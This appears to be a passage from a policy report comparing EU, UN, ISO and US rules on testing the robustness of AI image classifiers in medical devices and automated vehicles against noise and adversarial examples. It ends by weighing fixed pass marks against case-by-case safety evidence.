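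Suppose the camera and the lidar each miss a pedestrian in 5% of frames in clear weather and 60% in dense fog, and that 5% of driving is in dense fog. Each sensor then misses the pedestrian in 7.75% of frames overall. Both miss in 36% of fog frames, which brings the overall rate of shared misses to about 2%, compared with 0.6% if the two sensors' misses were unrelated. Almost nine in ten shared misses happen in fog. Remembering earlier frames, as RESBev does, doesn't help with a pedestrian neither sensor has detected yet. Fog affects radar much less, but MambaFusion doesn't use radar.

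## What regulators ask makers to test

To test how a classifier handles noise, someone has to choose the kind of noise, the attack and the accuracy that counts as good enough. Regulators mostly leave these choices to the maker. None of the texts below sets a noise level, a perturbation budget or a minimum accuracy on altered images. (The FDA is the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices.)

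| Text | Status in early December 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, but applies to AI medical devices only from 2 August 2028 | Errors, faults and "adversarial examples" |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft, not binding | Data quality, and inputs altered to cause errors |
| FDA guidance on device cybersecurity | Final, not binding | Attacks on software and networks |
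| UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cybersecurity | In force | A list of threats |
| UN Regulation 185, on automated driving | Adopted, not yet in force | Kinds of test and evidence |
| ISO 21448, on hazards without a fault | Voluntary standard | Limits of sensors and software, such as in bad weather |
| ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles | Voluntary specification | Safety of AI components, including robustness |

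### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires makers to design "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes most diagnostic software, to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The article doesn't define "appropriate".

Separate paragraphs cover accidental noise and deliberate attacks. The one on accidental problems requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Makers can achieve this partly through backup plans, which might include sending unreadable eye photographs to a specialist.

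A system must resist attacks by "unauthorised third parties" who exploit its weaknesses, and the maker's protection must include, "where appropriate", measures against adversarial examples. It's unclear whether these requirements cover the insurance fraud that Finlayson and colleagues imagined, because a dermatologist is entitled to send photographs to the insurer but not to manipulate the model's answer.

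Makers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use. Article 13 of the Act also requires them to state the robustness they tested and any known circumstances that could reduce it. So if a maker tests a model on blurred images and finds that blur lowers its accuracy, a hospital should learn this from the instructions.

Nolte and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, compare this wording with machine-learning research, where "robustness" covers both accidental and adversarial changes. They find shortcomings in the provisions and want their analysis to inform the technical standards that will support Article 15. A product that follows an official "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to comply. Such a standard could specify which corruptions and attacks to test against and set the pass marks, but the standards are late.

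Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, an unofficial checklist, shows how little the wording of the EU AI Act's robustness requirement demands on its own. One yes-or-no item is whether the maker has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult or imperfect conditions. A maker whose model did badly in those tests could still answer yes.

### When Article 15 reaches medical devices

The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because the standards were late. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and set two new dates. The rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed sensitive uses, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, including medical devices.

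Devices already on sale by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. If a company sells one unit of a scan reader in July 2028, it can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, have to comply by 2 August 2030.

The exemption could discourage improvements. Retraining a network to withstand noise might count as a significant change, and the maker would then have to bring the whole device into line with the Act, which it could avoid by leaving the weakness in place.

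Article 15 may also apply only partly to medical devices. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where makers can skip requirements of the Act because existing product law gives equal or better protection. These exemptions must not lower the overall level of protection.

A separate reform, which the Commission proposed in December 2025, could go further by making medical-device law the main framework for these products, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's public health committee backed the removal of duplicate requirements and called for tailored rules for AI devices (Calea Europeană, *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*). The committee's position is not yet law. TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing bodies, warns against taking medical devices out of the AI Act (*EU-Beratungen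 zu MDR/IVDR*, 2026), though its members have a commercial interest in mandatory testing.

### Why cars fall under other rules

Before a car maker can sell a new model in the EU, a national authority has to approve it against detailed technical rules, a process called type approval. The AI Act leaves this system in place. ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Annex I* reproduces the Act's list of product laws. The two main laws on vehicle approval are in the part to which only a few articles of the Act apply, and Article 15 is not among those articles.

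Articles 107 and 109 of the *EU AI Act* require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components. Article 15, one of these requirements, can therefore shape future rules for cars, but a manufacturer doesn't breach it by selling a car that misreads signs in fog. The European Parliament and Council describe a similar arrangement for aviation as a way to respect the sector's technical needs without interfering with its existing authorities.

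### UN rules and ISO standards for vehicles

Many of the EU's technical rules for cars come from a United Nations forum in Geneva. One of them, UN Regulation 155, has been in force since 2021 and requires a manufacturer to run a cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each type of vehicle and test its protective measures. An annex lists threats, mostly to servers, communications, software and updates, but the manufacturer must also consider any other relevant risk. A manufacturer could dispute whether a sticker on a stop sign is a cyber threat, because it doesn't alter the car's electronics.

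On 24 June 2026, the forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes them as common safety requirements with a shared method of validation. The rules come in two texts because countries belong to different UN agreements. One is UN Regulation 185, which countries can use for type approval. The other is a global technical regulation, which takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking, as the law firm Sidley (2026) explains. A new UN Regulation normally enters into force six months after the UN notifies member countries, so Regulation 185 could not take effect before late December 2026.

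According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the technical regulation requires four things of manufacturers:

- a safety management system
- tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads
- a safety case showing that the system can safely do all the driving
- monitoring and reporting after the vehicles go on sale

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For fog, a manufacturer might argue that the car always detects poor visibility early enough to slow down. It could support this with simulated fog, track tests and recordings from real roads. The approval authority must then decide whether the evidence covers the kinds of fog the car will meet. The new UNECE rules require manufacturers to demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules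 allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

Countries can add detail to the UN rules. In one meeting reported by GlobalAutoRegs, a delegate described a national regulation based on the UN draft, with additional and more detailed provisions. The UN's draft guidance contains examples but no new obligations (GlobalAutoRegs (2026)). In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes the rules but calls them a beginning, not a definitive validation of the technology.

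ISO 21448, published in 2022, can help a manufacturer build its safety case. It deals with hazards that arise when every part works as designed, such as glare obscuring a camera's image. Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they have been identified, then try to reduce both the known and the unknown hazards. The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria and has to justify them.

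ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies similar reasoning to AI components. It covers the choice of training data, the safety requirements for a model, the argument that the model meets them, and monitoring in use. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full standard. A manufacturer could use it to justify a test with a particular density of fog or a particular attack, but the manufacturer would have to choose the density or the attack.

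### The FDA's guidance

The FDA regulates most software that analyses medical images. The exemption for clinical decision support doesn't cover programs that process or analyse a medical image (Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*).

The FDA's main guidance on AI in devices is still a draft from January 2025. The 67-page document covers a product's whole life, from design to monitoring after sale (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). On 1 October 2026, the FDA made finishing it a top priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). An earlier FDA list had placed it in the second tier.

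In the draft, the FDA recommends that makers describe any quality checks on the input data and that they test models on data that represent the intended patients and equipment. Such tests would help reveal a model that fails on one hospital's scanner. The cybersecurity section includes "model evasion", which means altering inputs to make a model give a wrong answer. Neither part specifies how much blur, noise or perturbation to test.

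The FDA's separate guidance on device cybersecurity, which covers software in general, recommends that makers map possible threats, try to break into the device and feed it malformed data. These tests may not find adversarial perturbations, because an attacked X-ray is still a valid image file. To find them, a maker would have to identify altered images as a threat and then run an attack such as PGD. The guidance isn't enforceable, but a US law requires makers of connected devices to have a plan for handling vulnerabilities.

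The final guidance on AI may also be shorter than the draft. In January 2026, FDA Commissioner Marty Makary previewed plans to cut at least half of the agency's guidance documents on software and digital health and to emphasize monitoring after sale more, according to Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software*.

The FDA can set binding requirements, called special controls, for a type of device. On 30 November 2026, it published a final order for software that analyses pictures from a swallowed capsule camera. The special controls address risks such as algorithm failure and false positives, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026). Such controls usually require the maker to show that the device works under the conditions expected in use. They could also require tests with particular image corruptions, because each order covers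 a narrow type of device with its own typical noise.

### Recalls and fixed tests for American cars

American car makers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA doesn't approve a model before it goes on sale. Federal standards set fixed tests for parts such as brakes and lights, but none sets a minimum performance for an automated driving system's perception in noise or under attack.

NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a safety defect, even when the car meets every standard. It doesn't need to have predicted the problem, so its investigation of how Tesla's software performs in poor visibility can go ahead without an official test for fog. But the evidence of a defect often comes from crashes.

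A 2024 NHTSA standard sets fixed tests for automatic emergency braking. As adopted, it requires new cars from September 2029 to stop without hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph (100 km/h), and it includes tests with pedestrian dummies in daylight and darkness. The tests measure whether the whole car stops, so a manufacturer can't pass by improving only the detector's average score. But they exclude rain, fog and smoke, so a car can pass and still brake too late in fog.

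### Fixed pass marks or case-by-case evidence

Supporters of fixed tests can point out that results depend heavily on who chooses the attack. The compressed malaria classifier, for example, withstood FGSM far better than PGD. The maker of a model like this could report only the FGSM result and still truthfully say it had tested for robustness. A fixed test would also let a hospital compare two products, and a small regulator wouldn't need a specialist to find the flaw in every maker's argument.

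Supporters of case-by-case evidence can reply that no single test suits every device, because CT streaks, ultrasound speckle and faint tumours require different kinds and amounts of test noise. Makers would also train for whatever the test contained. Mintun and colleagues found that gains on a standard set of image corruptions shrink on unfamiliar ones, so makers could get better at passing a published test without making their products much safer.

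The attacks to use in a test are especially hard to specify in advance. A rule that required only AutoAttack would have missed most of the weakness in the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence, which collapsed only under an attack adapted to it.

Even a simple pass mark needs rules about sample size and repeat attempts. Suppose a regulator requires 90% accuracy on blurred scans, and a model's true accuracy is 88%. With 100 test scans, the model has about a one in three chance of passing by luck. If the maker can try five times with new scans and submit the best result, the chance rises to about 85%. With 1,000 scans and a single attempt, the chance is about 3%.

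Fixed tests make more sense for accidental noise than for attacks. Regulators could set a minimum standard for each type of device, with specialists limiting the blur or graininess to levels at which they can still read the images. An independent laboratory could keep the test images secret and change them regularly. For attacks, regulators could require an outside team with full access to the model to spend a set amount of time trying to make it misclassify images, without specifying which attacks to use. The maker would still have to argue that the remaining errors are acceptable, but it would no longer choose all the evidence.
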